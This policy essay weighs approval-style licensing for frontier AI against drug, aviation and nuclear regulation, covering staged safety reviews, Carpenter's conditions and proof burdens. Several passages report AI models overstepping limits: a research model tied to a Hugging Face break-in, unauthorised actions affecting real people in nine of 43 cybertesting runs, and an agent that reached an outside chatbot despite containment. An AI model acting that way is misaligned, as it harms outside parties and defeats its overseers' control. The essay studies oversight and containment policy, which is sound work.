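Drug law could focus on sale because a drug in a warehouse harms nobody, but a frontier model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. The OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research model that the company did not plan to release, so a law requiring approval before sale would not have applied to it. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking skills of Mythos 5, it deliberately allowed internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*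 (2026).

A company may also never sell its best model. In July 2026, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally. To cover such models, *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for AI licensing based on the approval of new aircraft, starts before training. A developer would need permission to train a very large model, and would agree on safety requirements with the regulator during training. It would then run tests to show that the model met each requirement. The regulator would repeat a sample of the tests, ideally without telling the developer which ones. This would help guard against the kind of fraud that pesticide regulators found at Industrial Bio-Test.

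OpenAI has introduced some gates of this kind for itself. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In November the company divided a model's life into three stages in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*:

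1. **Research.** The model trains in isolation from the internet. OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm.
2. **Internal use.** Employees use the model for real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code. Before this stage, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor, for example whether it writes down an intention to cheat in its reasoning.
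3. **Release.** OpenAI runs more safety tests, publishes the results and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. It continues to investigate misuse afterwards.

OpenAI requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review before internal use is the bigger departure from drug law, and recent incidents suggest that a review is needed at that point. OpenAI conducts the reviews itself, so it sets the standard, supplies the evidence and decides whether the evidence is sufficient. It also says it is working towards safety cases, and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

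Proof from before release can also go out of date. Developers update their models, customers train them further, and outsiders build tools that let an unchanged model do more. *Certified Safe* would require regular retesting for this reason. According to *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's rules require it to revise a model's safety report if later training changes the model's capabilities.

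A developer's options for dealing with an unexpected danger depend on how it released the model. If the model runs only on the developer's own computers, it is easier to withdraw than any drug. OpenAI says it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. In September, before it had tightened its controls, the company took two and a half hours to stop an agent that had found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. But if a developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies, because anyone who has downloaded them can copy them again. In 1937, by contrast, FDA inspectors recovered nearly all of the unused Elixir Sulfanilamide. This is a good reason to ask for much stronger proof before a developer publishes weights than before it offers the same model as an online service.

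### Carpenter's conditions

In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, lists seven conditions that made drug approval workable. He developed the analysis further with Carson Ezell later that year. The table applies the conditions to AI at the end of 2026.

| What approval needs | Does frontier AI have it? |
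|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | Partly. Companies name their models, but it is unclear which modified versions count as new ones |
| Identifiable companies and sites | Mostly, because few companies can afford to train the largest models. People who adapt published weights are harder to find |
| A known list of harms with measurable probabilities | Mostly not. Regulators can list some harms, but nobody has reliable odds for them |
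| Development that outsiders can see | Partly. Large data centres are visible, but internal use of a model is not |
| Experiments that the regulator knows about | Not by default, since companies choose most of their own tests |
| Agreed ways to interpret results | Mostly not. METR found several plausible readings of much of the evidence on Anthropic's research |
| A manageable industry and supporting institutions | Partly. There are few leading developers, but no equivalent of the doctors who control prescriptions |

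The third condition is the most serious gap. A drug can harm people in many ways, but reviewers know to check the liver and have data on how often other drugs have damaged it. For AI, Carpenter thinks regulators may need to imagine harms that have never happened, which could matter as much as estimating the probability of known ones. Defining the product is also difficult, because reviewers will spread their attention thinly and miss dangers if the definition is too broad, and some dangerous models will escape review if it is too narrow.

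Carpenter leaves open the possibility of approval for AI, and points out that several of the conditions were partly products of regulation. For example, the FDA knows about drug trials because companies have to register an experimental drug before testing it on people. The FDA had no formal definition of a well-controlled study until 1970, more than three decades after it began reviewing new drugs. A law could similarly require AI companies to register large training runs and report all their safety tests. That would go a long way towards meeting the conditions about visibility, but it could not supply the missing probabilities.

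### Whether a burden nobody can meet is a ban

Critics of licensing have a strong argument here. If OpenAI doubts that it can match the rigour of a nuclear safety case, and METR finds Anthropic's best argument inadequate, a law that demanded such proof would keep every frontier model off the market. Legislators who want a ban should say so and justify its harms, including the loss of models that help doctors or find software flaws before attackers do. Officials might instead accept weak evidence because they could not keep an entire industry closed, and the public would then trust an approval that meant little. The Atomic Energy Commission came close to this when it let construction start on the Lake Erie reactor before its own advisers were satisfied.

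Supporters of a strict burden can accept much of that and still think a ban is the right result for some hazards. If a developer cannot show that a model is unlikely to help start a pandemic, the missing evidence is a reason not to let everyone download it. American policy already treats some pathogen research this way. A burden that nobody can meet today may also become possible to meet later. The Asilomar organisers thought some experiments were too dangerous to do in 1975, but within five years the NIH had relaxed many of its rules because of evidence about weakened bacteria. That happened because researchers could keep working under containment, so a law that sets a strict burden should leave room for safety research on unreleased models. The recent break-ins show that such research is also risky and needs its own controls.

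Much of the disagreement is about the standard of proof. A law that demanded zero risk would clearly amount to a ban. If the law instead required a developer to satisfy independent experts that catastrophe is unlikely, Anthropic may already have met that standard for its July models. A company might meet it today and fail it next year with a stronger model, which is roughly how the law should work.

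Several proposals therefore require more proof for more capable models. A weak model might need only tests showing that it is weak. A stronger one would need tested safeguards, and the most capable would need a full safety case before training continued. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already has steps like these. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI will not deploy it until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. In August 2026, OpenAI had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

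OpenAI has since proposed applying this idea to the whole industry. Before passing each new threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A shared rule would help a cautious company, which now risks falling behind competitors if it stops alone. But the proposal does not specify the hardest parts, which are the first threshold and what a developer would have to do to pass it. Any such system also depends on tests that can detect when a model has reached a threshold, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's early-warning threshold suggest that companies may find out late.

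Another weakness of voluntary thresholds is that a company can change them when they start to constrain it. Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility. Amodei's argument is reasonable while the science is changing quickly and competitors face no such limit. But missing evidence may no longer count against Anthropic, as it would have under the earlier commitment.
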